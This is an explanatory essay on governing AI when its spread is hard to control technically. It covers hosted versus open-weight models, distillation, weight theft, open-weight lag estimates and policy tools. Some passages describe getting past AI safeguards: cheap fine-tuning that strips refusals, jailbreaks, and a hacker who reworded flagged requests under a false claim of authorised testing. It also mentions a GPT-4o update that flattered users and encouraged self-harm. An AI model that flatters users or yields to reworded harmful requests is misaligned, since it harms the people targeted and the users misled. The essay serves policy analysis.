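# Governing AI when its spread is hard to control by technical means

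## What it means to control the spread of AI

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and company practices that determine who may build and use AI systems, and for what. Much of it concerns the spread of AI abilities, which researchers call diffusion. An ability that only one company's model has at first, such as finding security holes in software, may later be available to many firms, governments and individuals. Developers try to limit diffusion by technical means. They keep a model on their own servers, build safeguards into it and secure its files. Governments can also limit diffusion, or reduce its effects, with laws, permits, inspections and treaties. Weak technical controls may or may not strengthen the case for political ones. That depends on what each can control, which depends on how models are made and how they get to users.

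### How a model is made

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made up of many layers of small, connected calculating units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a computer feeds examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds, the weights hold patterns of grammar, chemistry, programming and much else.

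*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. In pre-training, the network learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and teaches it to refuse certain requests. Engineers then build a product around the model, with a chat window, web access and filters. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

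Training an AI model produces a large file that can be copied like any other. Whoever holds the file can run the model and change it. Changing it through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples, takes far less skill, money and computing power than the original training run. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, expected that gap to keep widening.

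Computing power also matters when somebody uses the model, because every answer takes calculation. Small models run on modest equipment, but very large or heavily used ones are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, as NTIA noted. A published model file is therefore not equally useful to everyone who downloads it.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users send it requests over the internet, through an app or an API (a channel by which other software can query the model), but have no access to the weights. With an open-weight model, the developer lets anyone download the weights. There are intermediate steps, such as letting customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. But the most important step for control is making the weights public, which is also where *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release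 Risk Management* (2026) makes its main distinction.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Most such releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

In June 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with controls that illustrate what a host can do. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor the traffic. When one flags a request as related to cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on the outputs of a stronger one), a weaker model answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days so that its staff can investigate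 attacks that stretch over many requests. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, and only vetted organisations can use it. The company kept this arrangement for the next versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing security or biomedical work apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Anthropic can offer the same weights with different safeguards to different users only because they reach the model through its servers.

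Toh and Jain (2026) want the most capable models kept off public download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, their paper, lists what a host can do after launch: monitor use, limit its rate, detect odd activity, cut users off, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this for that copy. The table adds the controls that developers apply before launch.

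| Technical control | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Keeps dangerous material out of what the model learns | Survives best, though further training can put material back |
| Trained refusals | The model turns down harmful requests | Come with the file, but cheap fine-tuning removes them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Run on the provider's servers | Gone, unless the new operator chooses to run some |
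| Account checks and vetted access | Decide who gets which abilities | Gone |
| Monitoring, logs and rate limits | Expose misuse and slow it down | Gone |
| Safety updates | Reach all users at once | Optional; old copies keep working |
| Withdrawal of access | Ends use for one customer or for all | Gone |
| Security of the weights | Guards against theft and leaks | Pointless |

A model's trained refusals can be easy to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Customers have also stripped protections from hosted models through a provider's own fine-tuning service, but there the provider can notice and revoke access. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful examples out of the training data beforehand can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning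 as defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

After a developer publishes a model, other parties still have some control over it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the real oversight of open-weight models at the sites that distribute and run them, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where auditors and researchers can inspect a system. These sites can also take a model down, which stops many casual wrongdoers but not a determined one who has a copy or knows somebody who does. The French company Mistral has released a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol built so that no single party can control it.

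The features that make AI's spread hard to control also have benefits. They let a hospital run a model without sending patient data to an outside company, let speakers of small languages adapt one to their needs, and let independent researchers look for flaws.

Hosting a model doesn't give its developer full control either. Users find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that it gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, yet the company wrote at launch that preventing jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. The weights can also be stolen or leaked. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers. Meta's first Llama model had leaked online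 a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

### From a capability to its effects

An AI capability leads to harm through a chain of events, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) divides into five stages. Someone develops the capability; it spreads to various users; one of them uses it in a way that could cause harm; an initial harm follows, meaning that the first step of the plan succeeds or an accident happens; and the initial harm leads to a wider impact, which could be measured in lives, money or damage to national security. Real cases have far more steps, as the paper notes, but the simplified chain helps show at which stage each policy acts.

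Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a deceptive email tailored to one recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that measured part of this process. The researchers sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training, but the method would work the same way against a company.

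**Development.** AI companies train models that write fluent, persuasive text. None of them needs to have had phishing in mind.

Several of the companies publish their models' weights. The experimenters ran versions of Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma, Mistral and Phi on their own machines. They chose local models because they reasoned that a careful attacker would avoid a hosted service for secrecy.

An attacker collects staff email addresses and puts each into a search engine. One AI model condenses the facts about that person from the first five results into a profile. Another chooses a plausible sender and writes the message. Each personalised email costs about three cents.

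**Initial harm** occurs when an employee falls for the message and the attacker gets into the company's files. In the experiment, 10.0% of recipients clicked the link in a personalised AI-written email, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing and 24.2% for emails that people had personalised by hand. The study measured only clicks, which are the first step in a break-in, so the rate of actual harm would be lower.

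To illustrate wider impact, Bernardi and colleagues suppose that the company makes arms. The criminal sells the company's documents to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

Export controls on chips apply at the development stage, because they deny some would-be developers the computing power to train models. They can also have some effect after development, since running a large model takes chips too. Legal limits on publishing weights, or on whom a provider may serve, apply at the diffusion stage. Licensing can apply at either stage, depending on whether a developer needs permission to train a model or to release it.

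Monitoring can happen at several stages of AI development and use. An inspector may count chips in a data centre, test a finished model or collect reports of attacks, but none of this prevents anything until somebody acts on the information. Agreements between states can also apply at different stages, depending on which of the other tools they extend across borders.

Preparation for harm covers the last three stages, where society can avoid the misuse, defend against it or remedy the damage. The company in the example could take its staff directory offline, train employees to spot fake messages, let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and plant misleading documents among the real ones. Criminal law belongs here too. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the threat of punishment deters misuse beforehand, even though courts act only after the harm.

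The early tools can no longer stop the phishing models in the experiment from spreading, because the weights are public and no chip rule or licence can recall them. Those tools could still be used on a more capable model that nobody has yet trained or released, because all five stages are ahead of it.

### Technical control and political steering

Technical control means limits that engineers build into models, servers, chips or security systems. Political steering means action by governments and public institutions on who may build, sell, release or use AI, or on its effects. Some political steering, such as a law against fraud, requires no change to any model. But a single measure can be both, because the first term describes the mechanism and the second describes the authority behind it. A company that trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents because its managers think it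 wise is using technical control. If a statute requires that refusal, the measure is also political steering.

European rules show how public authority can lead to technical measures. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code recommends that makers of all general-purpose models, hosted or open-weight, adopt core technical safety measures before release. Because open-weight models are so hard to monitor after release, it recommends that their developers concentrate on safeguards beforehand, documentation and warning the firms that will build on the model.

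On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter that placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the controls applied to every location outside the United States and to all foreign persons. This included foreigners living in the country and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic's own non-citizen employees.

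To obey the government's directive, the company would have had to know each user's nationality at the moment of use. According to the trade site VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*, it could not do this reliably, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government's concern, as Anthropic understood it, was a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. By 1 July both models were back with an added safeguard. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. If the models had been open-weight, officials could still have forbidden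 their use, but Anthropic could not have suspended access to copies already downloaded or added the classifier to them.

### Two kinds of licence

The word "licence" causes some confusion in this field because it refers to two kinds of government permission. An export licence allows someone to send a controlled item abroad or to a foreign person, and the official who grants it considers where the item is going and who will receive it. A release licence allows a developer to develop a model or make it available to anyone, including people in the developer's own country, and the official considers whether the model is safe enough. A country may require either licence without the other. A model with a release licence could still need an export licence before a foreign customer may use it.

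Neither has much to do with the copyright licence that comes with most downloads of weights. The licence sets out the developer's private terms, some of which forbid certain uses, and it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's terms prohibited this.

The June order was legally an export measure, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind. In practice it worked much like the refusal of a release licence, because Anthropic could not shut out only foreigners. Anthropic objected partly to this. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process with clear rules and a basis in technical facts. Such a process would be a form of release control rather than a restriction on exports.

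## How AI capabilities spread despite technical barriers

An AI capability can spread beyond its first developer's control in several ways. Another company can train its own model to do the same things, or distil the original by training on its answers. A thief can copy the weights, or the developer can publish them. Users can also strip the safeguards from a model they already have. These methods differ widely in cost and speed, and one often makes another easier.

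### Cheaper independent training

A company can match a rival's model without access to it if it has chips, data, skilled researchers and enough money, and the amount of money needed falls every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace the fall to cheaper hardware and better training methods. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years. Better training methods get the same result from less computing. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a program labels photographs, the computing power needed for 93% accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Training a program to that accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

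Their model relates the performance of an AI model, p, to the money invested in training it, i:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time, with two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance, including for the richest developers. The developers who spend the most therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and stay ahead, even as older capabilities spread to the developers behind them.

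The biggest developers' lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task brings almost no improvement. The lead grows when the biggest developers raise their spending faster than everyone else, as they have historically, or keep better training methods to themselves.

A simple formula gives the time until a smaller developer can afford a capability. Suppose that training costs C0 dollars when the capability first appears, and that the cost halves every h months. After t months it is C0 × 2^(−t/h). Setting this equal to the smaller developer's budget, b, and solving for t gives:

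t = h × log2(C0/b)

The logarithm counts the halvings needed to bring the first cost down to the budget. In an example with invented numbers, the first cost is $100 million, the budget is $1 million and the cost halves every 8 months. The cost has to fall a hundredfold, which takes 6.64 halvings, or about 53 months, if the budget stays fixed. If the budget doubled every year, the wait would be about 32 months.

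Pilz and colleagues report two trends, in hardware and in methods, that together halve the cost of a given AI capability about every 6.5 months. At that rate, the cost falls a hundredfold in 43 months. The figure for methods comes from image recognition, but the cost of language models fell at a similar rate. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price. At that pace, a hundredfold fall takes four years.

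More recent figures suggest a faster pace. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which took about an eleventh as many operations and scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index of capabilities (148 against 150). If cost followed computing power, the cost of reaching a given level of capability would halve every 1.6 months, and the wait in the illustration would drop to 11 months. This is probably too fast for a general rate, because it rests on a single pair of models, Epoch AI marks the GPT-5 estimate as speculative, and Moonshot may have saved computing power by distilling other companies' models.

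Developers face obstacles besides cost. Pilz and colleagues note that a large training run is difficult engineering work that requires talented researchers, so a company with plenty of chips may still produce a poor model. A shortage of chips also slows independent training, although smuggling can ease the shortage.

### Distillation

To distil a hosted model, a developer needs a large supply of its answers, a reasonably good model to train on them, and some computing power. Distillation is an ordinary part of AI research. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms.

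In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies say the companies got around regional restrictions through a grey market of intermediaries and avoided detection by spreading their requests over many providers. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it makes training a frontier model much quicker and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled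 data.

The agencies say, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and then had to switch it off for almost three weeks. NIST, the US standards agency, had published test results for Kimi K3 by 23 July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers and trained on them within about six weeks. Either distillation works very fast, or the answers were added late to a model that was nearly finished.

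The advisory has at least one problem with dates. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025. This doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason to treat the details with care.

China had already answered similar accusations in July, when its commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In talks with the United States that month, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that American models' output was being used in increasingly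 sophisticated ways, partly to offset China's limited access to chips.

Sources disagree on how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The documents show that the practice is common, but they don't establish how much it helped. Measuring that would require comparing the same model trained with and without the distilled answers.

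Hosts can slow distillation. The agencies advise them to look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum use, and to share what they find with cloud companies and other model providers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. Ordinary safeguards help a little. A filter that blocks dangerous answers about biology keeps them out of a distiller's training data, but it doesn't prevent the distiller from using harmless answers to copy general skill in programming or reasoning.

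### Theft and leaks

Stealing a model's weights requires access to the developer's systems or an insider's help, and running the model then requires enough chips. Theft is potentially the fastest route, since the thief has the whole capability as soon as the copy is complete and pays nothing for training. The main obstacle is security. Bengio and colleagues found that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025, which suggests that either security works fairly well or thieves don't disclose what they have taken.

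A stolen model may not spread far, because a government that steals one has good reasons to keep it secret. A public leak, like that of Meta's first Llama model, has the same effect as an open release. Intruders can also steal training methods instead of weights. They must then train a model themselves, but the stolen methods make this cheaper and remove one of the advantages that keep leading developers ahead.

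### Open release and the removal of safeguards

A model becomes openly available as soon as one developer has the capability and is willing to publish it. After that, it spreads as fast as people can download it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same for copies of gpt-oss-120b that people had already downloaded.

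A developer's caution can delay a release, but only as long as other capable developers are cautious too. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish, with hardly any testing, a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. The least cautious developer with the capability therefore has the most influence on when the public gets it.

Removing a model's safeguards adds little to what it can do, but makes its existing abilities available to people the developer meant to refuse. If the model's weights are open, removing them takes modest computing power and some training examples. Casper and colleagues found thousands of open-weight text models that people had tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's protections and that researchers can only hope to make this more laborious. Users sometimes weaken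 a model's safety training by accident, as in a study cited by Özcan and colleagues in which well-meaning users were adapting a model for another purpose.

Some recent open-weight models have safeguards so weak that users hardly need to remove them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this with little effort.

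### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models take to match hosted ones. It compares their scores on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the first time a publicly available hosted model scored at least as well and the release of the open-weight model's weights. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the lag was 64 days. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

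Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. An open-weight model can count as having caught up even if its score is slightly lower, as long as the difference could be due to chance. If it must have the higher score, the average lag is two months longer.

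Other estimates cover narrower abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI's study measures hacking ability using 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also covers hacking.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind hosted models |
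|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 6 months for the best US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average; 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry, 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

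The true lag is probably somewhat longer than the general estimates suggest. Leading companies have unreleased models, which neither Raschka nor Epoch AI can count. Developers of open-weight models may also tune them more aggressively to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones.

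US government evaluators have mostly reported gaps in ability rather than time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 on building a working attack from a known software flaw. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Yet Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out, so a model can have a short lag in general ability and still be far behind in a particular dangerous skill.

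Even the longest of these lags is far shorter than the 53 months in the cost illustration, mainly because the developers who publish weights have much more than $1 million. At the illustrative rate, a rival with half the leader's budget is only one halving, or 8 months, behind, and distillation can shorten that further. Once such a rival publishes its model, the developer with $1 million doesn't have to train anything.

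How soon an AI capability spreads depends on the fastest route to it. If independent training would take four years but somebody publishes an equally capable model after five months, the capability is public after five months. Blocking distillation or theft would delay its release only if it also delayed whoever publishes first. The four-year wait applies only if every developer that reaches the capability sooner keeps its weights private and secure.

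### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The implications for policy depend on its aim. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two kinds of target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most capable at the time. For example, a government might want to know how quickly the leading companies are approaching AI that can do most human work. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid, regardless of how far the frontier has advanced.

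Because of the performance effect, the most capable models keep coming from the few developers with the most computing power, so a regulator targeting the frontier has a short list of companies to watch. The access effect makes a fixed capability harder to target. The number of developers that can reach that capability grows every year, and after an open release there is no longer a list of users. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

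Toner illustrates the problem by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become more intrusive and less effective. Although nuclear technology has not developed this way, the cost of achieving a given level of AI capability has kept falling.

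A delay can still be useful. Toner favours keeping new frontier models private at first, because the months before equivalents become public are an "adaptation buffer" in which society can prepare. Toner objects to treating permanent denial of access as the goal. The argument also covers only misuse by people, not the danger that AI systems themselves escape human control, which depends more on frontier models.

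### What still slows the spread

A model that is free to download still costs money to run. AISI used advertised prices to compare the cost of a simulated attack on a company network that used 100 million tokens. The attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also less capable and did not get as far into the network. These prices will not stop someone from attacking one target, but they may matter to someone who wants to attack thousands. An attacker who wants to avoid leaving records with a hosting company also has to supply their own hardware.

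The developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues consider this one of the more promising safeguards for open-weight models, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. In several experiments, filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective.

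Filtering training data seems to work best when the developer removes an entire field of science or engineering. It works less well for niche topics and for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Hacking is especially awkward to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Researchers also have no theory that predicts which abilities a model will learn from data that looks harmless.

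Filtering is also hard at full scale. Internet text comes in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter failed, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Casper and colleagues add that larger models, and models that learn more from each example, might need more thorough filtering, but nobody knows yet.

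Research on other lasting safeguards is at an early stage. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, including how to train models that resist tampering and how to test that resistance realistically. They also recommend staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and only then decides whether to publish the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later, which left little time to watch for unexpected uses.

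AISI has since tested the published model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, although neither completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June to vetted organisations only, and less than five months later anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability.

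## The argument from weak technical control to political control

Cases like Kimi K3.1 Pro lead many people to conclude that governments must do what developers cannot. The reasoning has three premises:

- Technical measures will not contain a dangerous capability for long.
- Its spread will do serious harm unless something else intervenes.
- Political institutions can act where technical measures cannot.

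If all of them hold, the case for political steering grows stronger as technical control gets weaker.

The main evidence that containment fails is how quickly open-weight models catch up, but hosted models can also help attackers. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his working files. He had given the models vague, unskilled instructions and told them he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. A provider that sees only the request can't tell such a user from a real security tester.

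The premise about harm is more disputed. In July 2026 a group of technology companies signed an open letter calling for an open AI ecosystem that reaches every sector of the US economy (Microsoft, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with much of the letter but not with its assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology.

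Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more optimistic about software. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point to automated bug-finding tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until it crashes. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet they became a mainstay of defence, partly because defenders have fuller access to the systems they test. They concede that the transition was rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites and search engines.

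The premise about harm therefore needs separate evidence for each capability. The Addis Ababa case shows that attackers gain from AI. Judging whether attackers or defenders gain more would also require knowing how many flaws defenders found and fixed with the same models.

### Guarding the chokepoints or accepting the spread

People who accept all the premises can still disagree about what governments should do. One answer is to tighten control where it still works. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states should keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Its nonproliferation plan has three parts.

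**Compute security** means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers from moving them. A seller would need an export licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be. The chips' built-in software could also estimate their location from signal delays and shut them down if they were in the wrong country. The paper argues that this should limit what rogue actors can do because a model's benchmark scores correlate closely (over 95%) with the computing power used to train it.

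Information security protects model weights and research ideas. Hendrycks and his co-authors want companies to be able to stop well-funded terrorists, and employees who would publish weights out of conviction. They consider it implausible that companies could keep out a rival superpower's spies. Trying would mean removing many foreign researchers, and Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies. They also regard public release as potentially a far greater threat than theft by a superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to build a biological weapon. They therefore propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

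**AI security** covers models that the public can use. Developers would filter traffic, check customers' identities and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Legitimate virologists could get wider access. Governments would test the safeguards, since much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. The proposal favours liability over release licences, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. If a model helped someone cause a catastrophe, the law would presume its developer partly responsible.

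These pillars depend on each other more than the plan suggests. Compute security works best against an attacker who has to train a model. Someone who downloads a model needs only enough chips to run it, and AISI's simulated attacks were cheap. Chip controls could still stop a group from training its own model or running thousands of copies, but they do little against a single attack that uses a published model. Much of the plan therefore depends on preventing publication.

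The other answer is to accept the spread and reduce the damage. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Uren takes a similar view of hacking. He calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk.

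Both answers require political action, because resilience takes laws, budgets and agencies just as chip controls do. Weak technical control can therefore be a reason for more political action on either view, but it doesn't settle whether governments should restrict who has a capability or limit what anyone can do with it.

### Political tools that need a technical handle

Some political tools work only through the technical controls they are supposed to replace. A law requiring providers to check customers' identities has no effect on someone who runs a model at home. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 worked quickly because Anthropic could switch the models off.

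Hendrycks and colleagues argue that managing AI risk is not primarily a technical challenge. They distinguish "tame" technical problems, which have clear criteria for success, from "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and change with each attempt to solve them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is tame, while getting countries to cooperate on nonproliferation is wicked. But several of the wicked problems they describe would be even harder without technical means of control. Officials can enforce chip controls more easily if chips report their location, and they can require customer checks only if a company is supplying the customers.

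A small formula shows how much this dependence matters. The formula and its numbers are an invented illustration, not an estimate. Let H be the harm that a capability would do without technical control, and let c be the strength of that control, measured as the share of the harm it prevents. Political action then removes a share e of what remains. Its benefit, B, is:

B = (1 − c)He

Suppose H is 100. The table compares a political tool that always removes 40% of the remaining harm with one whose effectiveness depends on technical control.

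| Strength of technical control, c | Harm left for politics to address | Benefit if e = 0.4 | Benefit if e = 0.8c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 36 | 7.2 |

If the tool's effectiveness, e, is fixed at 0.4, the argument works, because the benefit of political action rises from 4 to 20 to 36 as technical control, c, weakens. If e = 0.8c, the benefit becomes B = 80c(1 − c), which rises from 7.2 to a peak of 20 at c = 0.5 and then falls back to 7.2. Weaker technical control therefore strengthens the case for this tool only until c falls to 0.5. Below that point, the tool loses its effect faster than the harm grows, so weaker control undermines the case.

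Many real tools depend only partly on technical control. If e = 0.2 + 0.4c, for example, the benefit rises from 5.6 to 20 and then to 21.6 as technical control weakens. Most of the gain comes early, and further weakening adds little.

A larger benefit also doesn't mean that political action makes up for the lost control. With e fixed at 0.4, the harm that remains after political action still grows from 6 to 30 to 54.

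Preparation for harm comes closest to the fixed case. A company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Criminal law also applies regardless of which model the offender used, although investigators lose a source of evidence when no provider keeps logs.

Release licences and legal limits on weights depend more on control over a model's spread. They work only if the developer is within the state's reach and the model is not yet public. Developer liability has similar limits. It can make a company more careful before release, but it can't undo a release, and the courts may not be able to reach a foreign developer.

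A legal rule can also fail to reach the people it is meant to stop, whatever the level of technical control. Amodei argued that forbidding US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would mostly protect American AI companies from competition, because the people who might use such a model for an attack are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. In the formula, e would be close to zero for this ban.

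Chip export controls apply to physical goods, so governments can still enforce them after somebody publishes a model, though they matter mainly for models that nobody has trained yet.

Some kinds of monitoring depend on controlling a model's spread, and others don't. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre even if every model is public, but records of what people ask a model exist only where a host keeps them. An agreement between states depends on that control as much as the tool it extends across borders does.

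The value of c also varies between models. On the same day, it may be high for a model that a company has just finished training and close to zero for last year's best model. A release licence could then be very useful for the new model and almost useless for the old one. The general argument that governments must regulate AI because technical control is weak leaves out this difference.

### The objection to extraordinary intervention

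The formula includes only benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan object to the downsides, which they expect to grow as control weakens. Their May 2026 essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) praised their view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, but asked what would follow if it were wrong. By their account, he concluded that AI is abnormal, which implied support for "extraordinary" rules against selling products that the government considers too dangerous.

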